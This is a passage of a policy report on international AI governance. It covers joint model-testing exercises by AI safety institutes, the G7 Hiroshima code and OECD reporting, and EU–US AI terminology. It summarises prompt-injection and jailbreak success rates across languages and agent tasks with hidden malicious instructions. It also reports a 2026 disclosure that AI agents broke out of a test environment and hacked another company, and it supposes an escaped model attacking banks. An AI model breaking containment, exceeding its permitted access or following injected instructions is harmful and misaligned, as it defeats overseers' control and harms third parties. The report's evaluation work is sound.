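Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), published on the day the Paris summit opened. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

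They accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Japan's institute found the largest gap in its own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to override a model's instructions. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

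*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, cites the exercise as evidence that safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English.

Even a faithful translation can change what a prompt tests. The Canadian annotators, who worked on Cantonese, found a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that helps someone copy it is harmless there but may help them break the law in another country.

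Grading caused further disagreement. The exercise produced thousands of answers, and testers often leave grading to another AI model, known as a judge. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the annotators rejected 81 and the judge rejected only 41, all of which the annotators had also rejected. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported about 10% of these answers as unacceptable, instead of 20%.

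The judge erred most often when a model gave a warning and then harmful information. For example, one user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what such a test requires and advised him to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because of the detail. The judge and the human annotators may disagree more than these figures indicate, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

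Human annotators also disagreed sometimes. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright protection. The English and French answers were similar in content, but the English annotator thought the English one was too vague to act on, while the French annotator rejected the French one as too practical.

### Agents and their settings

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the first part, agents worked with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password.

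On average, the agents behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks with one model and 23% with the other. The failures were not all harmful, since they included technical errors on innocent tasks. The two judges disagreed with the human annotators more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

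An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. On tasks with an innocent user, including those with a hidden malicious instruction, both agents scored better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators thought this was because the agents struggled to follow such instructions and use their tools in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improved.

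In the second part, Britain, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time and measured how well agents solved hacking challenges. Seah and colleagues call the two models E and F.

| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Set of challenges: Intercode or the harder Cybench | About 57% to 68% on Intercode, 8% to 11% on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; little effect on Model F |
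| Prompt: extra instructions or examples for reasoning | Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62% on Intercode, Model F from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%; not significant in the overall analysis |
| Tools: one of the two main tools removed | Small decline; the agents found other ways to run the same commands but used far more tokens |
| Token limit: doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |

The choice of challenges mattered more than any setting. Among the settings, temperature had the clearest effect, but only on one model. Seah and colleagues name Model F as the temperature-sensitive model in their key findings, which contradicts their data. Model F also had other settings that limited its randomness, so two institutes that use the same temperature may still test a model under different conditions. South Korea found no significant effect of temperature in the fraud and leakage tests.

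Prompts, tools and token limits may matter more than these results suggest. The exercise covered only two models, and neither could solve many of the harder challenges under any settings. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide the abilities of a more capable model.

The number of attempts also affects the results, as it did in the British and American test of o1. On 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

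Some failures came from technical faults rather than from the model. The instructions for one challenge were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. If one institute repairs such faults and another doesn't, their scores will differ even when they use identical settings.

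### The same test on different software

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by institutes in Singapore and South Korea. The two institutes gave three models 12 office tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing files for a new employee, and ran each task ten times per model. They used the same tasks, scoring criteria and judge, but each built its own testing software.

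On the six tasks designed by Singapore, the best model completed 35 of 60 runs (58.3%) fully correctly and safely on Singapore's software, but only 21 of 60 (35%) on South Korea's. For each of the other two models, the two results differed by less than four percentage points.

The institutes differed widely on correctness but almost agreed on safety. The best model handled data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in South Korea. Both institutes would have told a government that this model rarely leaks data in such tasks, but they would have disagreed about how well it does the work.

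Their software differed in several ways. In South Korea's version, an agent had to use a special tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and the user took turns. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run. They deliberately kept these differences to see how results on the same problem would vary with the conditions, so the experiment cannot show which difference lowered the score.

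### A name without "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

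There is a good argument that the change narrowed the mission. In 2024 the members had said that their institutes would "suggest solutions" to the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm, and that the Network would build a common understanding of both risks and safeguards. Measurement covers only part of this, because an institute can measure how much a model helps an attacker without recommending what to do about it. The British announcement of the new name mentions trust, adoption and jobs, but not risks or harm.

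The UK government says that the Network has exchanged knowledge on evaluation and measurement since its creation. The joint exercises support this account. The pilot's participants said they were not trying to produce new safety results, and the later reports focused more on methods than on findings about particular models.

The members are right about the work done so far, and the new name describes it better than the old one did. But the new name could limit what the Network does next. A member could easily have proposed joint advice on safeguards under the 2024 mission, but others can now more easily reply that this is not the Network's job.

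### The guidance of July 2026

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice guidance. It came 20 months after the pilot and is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists four subjects:

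- defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks that suit it
- making results comparable, through attention to the model's settings and the scoring criteria
- improving elicitation in repeated rounds, to measure performance at a level that suits the purpose
- running the evaluation, including which logs to keep and how to find faults

The guidance builds on an earlier NIST publication, AI 800-2, and deals with most of the problems from the exercises. Good logs, for instance, had allowed the institutes to find the error in Singapore's maths score. But its list of subjects does not include how far two results may differ before they count as a disagreement, or what score should count as dangerous.

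Members postponed further work on agents, although agents had caused much of the difficulty in the exercises. They also published separate papers on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product rather than only the model inside it. France's institute recommended that evaluators with little time or money first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's institute argued for being as transparent as possible about methods while withholding details that could help attackers or let developers train their models on the test.

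### The distance from mutual recognition

The Network's mission statement does not commit members to accept one another's results in place of their own. Members may share results from domestic evaluations, but they have not promised to act on them. Even Britain and the United States ran tests of o1 that NIST called "separate but complementary".

The exercises are still a necessary step, because governments cannot know whether to trust one another's results until they have compared some. But the institutes corrected Singapore's score only because they could read each other's code and transcripts. A government that accepts a finished result may see neither, and would then miss a similar error. Openness was easy in the pilot because the model and all the questions were public, but even the Canadian paper, which favours transparency, supports keeping test datasets on biological weapons and cyberattacks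 secret. Recognising foreign results would save governments the most work in these areas, where those results are hardest to check.

Many governments would also struggle to judge a foreign test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports on how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most had made good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. The report, prepared for the World Internet Conference with many Chinese contributors, recommends coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Governments would need comparable results before they could accept one another's, but three years after Bletchley, producing them was still only a recommendation.

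Governments may be able to recognize some of each other's test results sooner. Singapore and South Korea got closely matching results when they tested whether one model leaked data, even though they used different software. Governments could start with the questions on which repeated joint tests produce matching results, and continue to run their own tests on the rest.

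## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

The G7's Hiroshima Process deals with the companies that build AI models and do most of the testing, whereas the Network of institutes compares how governments test them. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In 2023 they agreed on a code of conduct that lists eleven things a developer of advanced AI should do. They later added a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code.

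### From Hiroshima to the policy framework

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit on 20 May, the leaders told their ministers to start a process on generative AI that year, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental forum. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), reproduces the instruction. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. The code of conduct that came out of the process five months later names biological weapons and cyberattacks, neither of which the leaders had mentioned.

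The OECD surveyed G7 members about generative AI, and their digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September. On 30 October, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. They gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider policy framework. The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

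The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts:

1. an analysis of the main risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI, the subject of the OECD's survey
2. guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, including those who only deploy or use it
3. the code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI
4. joint projects to develop tools and best practices for responsible AI

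The principles and the code overlap heavily. The first principle, as given in the National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles and code conduct artificial intelligence*, has the same wording as the heading of the code's first action. Under each heading, the code adds a few paragraphs on what a developer should do.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no numerical threshold for which systems qualify. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse it. The G7 tells them not to develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, but does not define a substantial risk.

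Eight of the eleven actions have a close counterpart in the commitments that American companies had made at the White House in July 2023:

| Action | What the G7 asks of developers | White House counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Test for risks throughout development, especially before release, and reduce the risks they find | Testing before release |
| 2. After release | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse; consider rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Reporting of vulnerabilities by outsiders |
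| 3. Transparency reports | Publish a report on each significant new release, with its limits, its risks and the results of tests | Publishing capabilities and limits |
| 4. Incidents and information | Share information on incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Sharing information on risks |
| 5. Risk policies | Adopt, disclose and update policies on risk and privacy; train staff in them | None |
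| 6. Security | Protect model weights, servers and data, including against insiders | Protecting model weights |
| 7. Content marking | Use watermarks or similar methods where technically feasible; try to build tools that let users check content | Marking AI-generated content |
| 8. Research | Invest in research and tools that reduce risks | Research on societal risks |
| 9. Public benefit | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Using AI on major problems |
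| 10. Standards | Help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate | None |
| 11. Data | Manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and copyright | None |

Inflection AI, one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in July, welcomed the overlap between them and the G7 code. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* said that the code built on those commitments and made them operate globally. This mattered most for companies outside North America, such as Japan's large technology firms, which had made no commitments to the White House.

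Two of the three additions, actions 10 and 11, are also the most softly worded actions. In them, the G7 mostly "encourages" developers, whereas elsewhere it usually says what they "should" do. The leaders had chosen copyright as one of their topics in May, but developers only have to consider "appropriate" safeguards for it and obey laws that already bind them.

### Action 1: testing for risks

The first action is the most detailed, and the closest to what the AI safety institutes do. Developers should use a combination of methods, such as red-teaming, and both internal and independent external testers. They "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk, "as appropriate":

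- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help for people who do not work for a state
- cyberattacks
- dangers to health and safety, for instance from a system that can control machinery or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democracy and human rights, such as disinformation
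- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, sector or community

The G7 code's agenda is wider than the one at Bletchley two days later, because it lists bias and disinformation alongside weapons and self-copying models. But each company decides how much of the list to apply. The table shows what the G7 wrote, what it left to the developer, and, in a last column that is not part of the code, what an outsider would need to see to check compliance.

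| In the text | Left to the company | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external testing | Who counts as independent, and how much time and access they get | A report by the testers themselves, naming the version of the model |
| Tests at several checkpoints, particularly before release | How many, and when | Dated results, next to the dates of training and launch |
| Attention to seven kinds of risk | Which ones are "appropriate" for this model | A line on each of the seven, with reasons for any the company skipped |
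| Measures to prevent "unreasonable risks" | What is unreasonable | A limit that the company wrote down before the tests, and a second test after each fix |
| Secure testing environments | How secure | An outside inspection, and logs of any attempt by the model to get out |
| Traceable data, processes and decisions | How detailed the records are, and who may read them | Records that lead from the decision to release back to the tests |

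The code of conduct does not distinguish between cursory and thorough external testing. A company could hire an outside firm for three days, let it use the model only through the public interface, and truthfully report independent external testing. Another company could give a team of biologists and hackers six weeks with an early version that has no safeguards, and would learn far more about its model. The code also does not specify any test result that would oblige a company to hold its model back.

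Most of the evidence in the last column would stay inside the company. Action 1 requires developers to keep documentation but not to publish it. Under action 3, developers should publish "details of the evaluations" and the results of red-teaming, so how much outsiders learn about the tests depends on how each company interprets "details".

The line about secure environments received little attention in 2023. It looks more important since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The G7 had named the right precaution but had not defined a secure environment, so developers had no standard to check theirs against.

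### From a code to a questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" with the OECD and others. Italy took this up during its 2024 G7 presidency. After the Trento Declaration of 15 March, members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how developers apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tested its questionnaire that summer on 20 organisations in ten countries, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

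The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections: eight on identifying risks, eight on managing them and on security, five on transparency, eight on governance and incidents, two on content marking, four on research, and four on benefits to society. Companies explain, for example, how they define "unreasonable risks", whether they use independent experts, and how they restrict access to model weights. They answer almost all the questions in free text.

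The questions cover an organisation's usual practices. None covers which outside testers examined a particular model or what they found. Some also allow for the possibility that a company does nothing. For example, a developer could answer "never" to the question "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" and would have completed that part of the form.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation that submits a report comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not judge the content of the answers, which the organisation attests are true to the best of its knowledge. The organisation then appears on a public list, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD estimates that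 completing the form takes three to four hours.

The only sanction is removal from the list, which the OECD may impose on an organisation that gives false information, acts contrary to its own report, or fails to update the report within a year. But since the OECD doesn't verify what companies write, a journalist, a rival or an employee would usually have to expose a false answer first. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a firm that reports strict testing and then does less risks removal, while the same loose testing would be safe if the firm had reported it from the start.

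### Who answered

According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies pledged at the launch to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. All thirteen reported, a better record than that of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul, although answering a questionnaire is much easier than setting limits on one's own models.

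The OECD published 19 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in the spring of 2025 and had 24 by late November. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers all 24. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American organisations seven. Canada and Germany had two participants each, while South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had one apiece. By May 2026, India's Infosys had become the 25th organisation to report. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy had taken part, even though all three governments had agreed the code and Italy had overseen the work on the questionnaire.

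Organisations can take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This leaves out companies based in China. Meta and xAI were eligible but did not report.

The list also includes organisations that are clearly not frontier developers. Six of the 24 had fewer than 250 employees, and one was a South Korean preparatory school. The G7 wrote the code for the most advanced systems, but these organisations are eligible because the OECD uses a wider scope, which covers even spam filters. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the OECD accepts any organisation that develops or deploys a system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

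The reports run from 9 to 60 pages. In the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled, Microsoft's is the longest, Google's has 28 pages, the school's has 14, and Anthropic's has 10. Length is a poor measure of safety, and about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Still, a reader comparing Microsoft's testing with Anthropic's has to start with two very different kinds of document.

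### What the answers showed

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which analyses the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It also found that companies with many consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed the information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some of the larger ones were trying out watermarks or similar tools. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier article on the first 19 reports, found that companies differed widely in what they disclosed about training data.

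Action 7, which covers watermarks, applies only "where technically feasible", and the reports show that most participants did not yet have such tools or were not using them. Governments can learn from these voluntary answers which parts of the code are still aspirations, since a company has little reason to deny that it lacks something most of its competitors also lack.

Comparing companies is harder because their responses differ in scope and perspective. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with information on specific models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the other 10 took a mixed or other approach. Several marked questions as "not applicable". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributes part of the wide variation to the form's lack of structure.

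MLex reported that when the OECD opened its platform, the AI researcher Sara Hooker wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the developers' responses, and doubted that voluntary commitments would be actionable in the long term. But she found it interesting that the OECD was standardising some of the questions.

Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, because a company has to find out who is responsible for each practice before it can describe it. The reports cannot show whether any model became safer as a result.

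Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalize honesty. This concern is valid as long as nobody checks the answers, since a company that admits to a gap would rank below one that conceals the same gap. But the OECD created the framework partly to make companies' measures comparable, and asking readers not to compare them would largely defeat that purpose. Checking a sample of answers would address the concern about honesty better than banning rankings.

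### What self-reports leave out

Outside assessors can record gaps that a company would be unlikely to report on its own form. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, notes that Anthropic's main safety policy did not specify how the company would look for entirely new kinds of risk before releasing a model, although its red-teaming and its rewards for outsiders who find flaws could help. It also reports that xAI had numerical thresholds for deaths and economic damage from malicious use but no formal process for identifying risks. It found no public safety framework for three other companies.

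The Institute worked from public documents, however, so it could not see what companies do in private either. Neither method replaces testing the model, which can reveal that a safeguard fails even if the company believes it works.

Participation is also voluntary. The OECD reports that all 19 organisations in the first round used several layers of protection, but these organisations were willing to publish an account of themselves, so the finding may not be true of the industry as a whole.

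### The process in 2026

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, made recruiting participants for the framework a priority. On 28 May, the day before a meeting of digital ministers, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris. The new form combines multiple-choice questions with free text and covers AI agents. Model developers, application developers and deployers each answer the questions relevant to their role. These changes deal with several complaints about the first round.

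More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. Japan's ministry counted 57, and the OECD's published list has 55 names. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, reported that 56 French organisations had joined, but this is almost certainly the total for all countries, since at least 18 on the OECD's list have their headquarters outside France. The French organisations include the AI developer Mistral, the advertising company Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

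Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged again, and Canada's Cohere joined. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in 2025, are not on the list. They may have reported later, but their absence shows why the number of participants is a poor measure of success. For the risks in action 1, a report from Google matters more than reports from a dozen companies that build applications on other developers' models.

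In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 (2026) ministers praised the revised framework and announced talks with members of the Network and the OECD on making risk assessments more comparable. They mentioned misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as design flaws, but not loss of control.

G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. They promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The code did not apply to this problem because it covers only what developers should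 do.

By 2 October, 31 organisations had submitted reports under version 2.0, so at most a little over half of the 57 that made pledges in May had fulfilled them. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis but accepts them at any time, so the number may still rise.

#### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. France then issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. A chair's statement records the discussion and commits members to less than a declaration they have all adopted. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement's contents from the Japanese government's translation.

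This time the statement lists unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, alongside cybersecurity problems and deliberate misuse. The summer's accidents, which happened between the two meetings, probably explain the change. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and the statement calls for coordinated sharing of information on risks and incidents. It proposes using existing bodies and frameworks for this work, including the Network, the international standards organisations and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

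It also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group. Four G7 groups deal with parts of the subject: one on digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial supervisors and one under the foreign ministries. If an escaped model attacked banks in several countries, all four could claim a role in the response. The new group would coordinate them in serious, fast-moving incidents. Members have not decided whether to create it, and the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

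Japan's Friends Group, for governments that support the aims of the process, had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. Members do not have to require their own developers to report.

### Incident reporting in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers a comparison for judging how much firmer the G7's text could have been. Both codes cover incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out the European duties.

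| | G7 code, action 4 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | "Work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents | Report serious incidents |
| Recipient | Other developers, the public and authorities, "as appropriate" | The relevant authorities |
| First report | No deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Updates | None specified | Every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident |
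| Final report | None specified | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Contents | Not specified for incidents | Timeline, harm, people affected, the model's role, causes and corrections |
| Records | "Appropriate" documentation, under action 2 | Kept for at least five years |

A company that learned on 1 March of a serious incident involving its model would owe European authorities a first report between 3 and 16 March. If it resolved the problem on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June. Under action 4 of the G7 code, it could wait until the summer to tell other companies, or tell nobody if it judged that sharing was not appropriate. A breach of action 4 would be harder for officials to prove than a missed European deadline, because they would have to argue about what was appropriate.

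Signing the European code is voluntary too, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents whether or not they sign. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, although the company had answered the OECD's questions about incidents earlier that year. Either the Institute overlooked those answers, or they were not specific enough to count.

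### Was this the most that seven governments could accept?

Critics of voluntary codes would say that the G7's leaves everyone free to read it as they like, and the wording allows this. "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches," the G7 wrote, and the word "appropriate" gives companies the same freedom. The code has no audits or legal sanctions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites studies of 84 sets of AI ethics principles which found that principles rarely provide lasting protection without such measures.

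One defence of the voluntary code is that the G7's members could not have agreed on anything stricter. President Biden signed his executive order on AI the day they published the code, while the EU was still negotiating a binding law, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted. Britain planned no new law. The G7 cannot legislate, and a treaty would have taken years. Its members presented the code as guidance for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the framework as a promising sign of alignment and call it the first policy package on AI that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

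The reply is convincing on penalties and limits on dangerous capabilities, because nothing in the members' domestic policies in 2023 suggests that they would all have accepted either. A shared list of duties also had some value for a Japanese company that had made no promises in Washington, and for governments that had no rules of their own.

But the reply does not account for the text's vagueness on points that require no legal power. The G7 could have asked developers to name their outside testers, state which version of a model they had tested, and list which of the seven risks they had left out. Any member could have accepted this without changing a law, and companies could still have refused. The OECD's move to structured questions in 2026 shows that a more precise form was possible within the same voluntary arrangement.

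The practices that companies report under the code are also difficult to attribute to it. Hersey notes that their answers emphasise EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If companies do more testing because European law requires it, their Hiroshima reports describe that testing but are not the reason for it.

A deadline for reporting incidents would be the easiest improvement. France, Germany and Italy belong to the EU, which already uses one, and the October statement supports a common approach to sharing information on incidents. The G7 could add a voluntary deadline to action 4 without waiting for the high-level group, since it described the code in 2023 as a "living document" that it would update as necessary.

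## Matching two rulebooks: the EU–US council and the US–Singapore crosswalk

The G7 countries wrote a new code together, but governments can also keep their existing frameworks and work out how they correspond. The United States tried this with the EU and Singapore in 2023. It drew up a shared list of AI terms with the EU through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides, and published a crosswalk with Singapore that matched an American framework to a Singaporean one. American officials drew on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, in both projects.

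### The NIST framework

NIST released the framework in January 2023 as guidance for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It applies to any industry, and to buyers of AI as well as developers. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions. A hospital that buys software to pick out urgent X-rays might apply them like this:

- *Govern*: the hospital makes a named doctor responsible for the software and writes a policy on its use.
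- *Map*: staff record what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, for instance because its developer trained it only on adults.
- *Measure*: they choose metrics and test the software, perhaps by comparing how many urgent cases it misses in different age groups.
- *Manage*: they decide which risks to deal with first, and have a radiologist check every child's X-ray.

The first function covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. The four functions contain 19 categories, which NIST divides into subcategories. A separate playbook suggests actions.

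NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, including how many missed cases are too many, and its framework creates no legal duty to use it. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), written while the framework was still a draft, describes it as "not a compliance mechanism". Other governments could match their own frameworks to NIST's fairly easily because it does not presuppose American law.

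### The transatlantic roadmap

The roadmap is dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and covers trustworthy AI in general rather than frontier models. Ministers met outside Washington four days later for the council's third meeting. The US trade representative's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) lists Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission among the chairs.

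The two sides planned to work on three subjects:

1. shared terms, such as "risk" and "bias"
2. technical standards and tools, including a public collection of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness
3. the monitoring of AI risks, including a list of known and new risks and tests that both sides could use

They launched an expert group for each at the council's fourth meeting, in May 2023, as AmCham Norway's *Input on the First Edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy* records.

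The roadmap lists points on which the two sides might disagree, and these cover most of what a company would want to know: who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. According to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), officials told interested groups at an event that each side would keep "full autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the council the main forum for transatlantic work on AI but thought its non-binding nature limited what it could achieve.

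Vestager also used the May 2023 meeting to promote a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, open to other countries. The EU and the United States pursued the idea in the G7, which released the Hiroshima code at the end of October, and never published a separate transatlantic code. Earlier in October, the United States and Singapore had still referred to a "potential multilateral AI Code of Conduct", according to CDOTrends' *SG, US Forge New Path In AI Governance*.

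### Sixty-five terms

The experts on terminology finished first. Their list, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 31 May 2023 with 65 terms. For most of them it shows a European definition, an American one and the final choice. The experts settled differences by taking one side's text or by combining the two:

| Term | European definition | American definition | Final definition |
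|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems | Under defined conditions, a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | The American one |
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even with new kinds of input | Early estimates are close to later ones | The European one |
| Robustness | Technical robustness, plus social robustness: the system takes account of the setting in which it operates | The system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances | Both, with the American text for the technical part |

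Suppose a recruitment tool consistently gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group. It doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property, so it could count as safe under the final definition. If its scores stay just as consistent when the application format changes, it is also robust in the American sense. A critic could still object under the European half of the robustness definition, because the tool ignores its social setting and causes harm. By combining the two texts, the experts kept a concern that the American definition left out.

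They chose between two ideas of safety. The European definition does not clearly cover the harm when someone deliberately uses a model to plan an attack, because that harm is not an accident. The final version can cover it if the "defined conditions" include malicious users, but the list does not specify who defines those conditions.

The column headings make the disagreement look more official than it was. The experts took the "European" definition of safety from a research paper on accidents in machine learning, and some of the "American" definitions from the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to which European countries also belong. Most of the documents they were reconciling had no legal force. They also left out terms that legislators were still debating, and stated that they did not aim at "complete harmonisation". This was sensible, since a committee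 of experts should not settle the meaning of a law before parliament does, but it left the list unable to resolve the disagreements with the greatest legal consequences.

*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) had warned of this danger in February. If the council defined "bias" too narrowly, its definition might not cover every type of discrimination that EU law addresses, and it could pre-empt the legislators. The paper called for elected lawmakers to define such concepts.

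In the first edition, the experts defined bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. In the second, they broadened the definition to any "differential treatment of different groups", with a separate entry for harmful bias. Software that sends breast cancer screening reminders mainly to women is biased under the new definition, but not harmfully.

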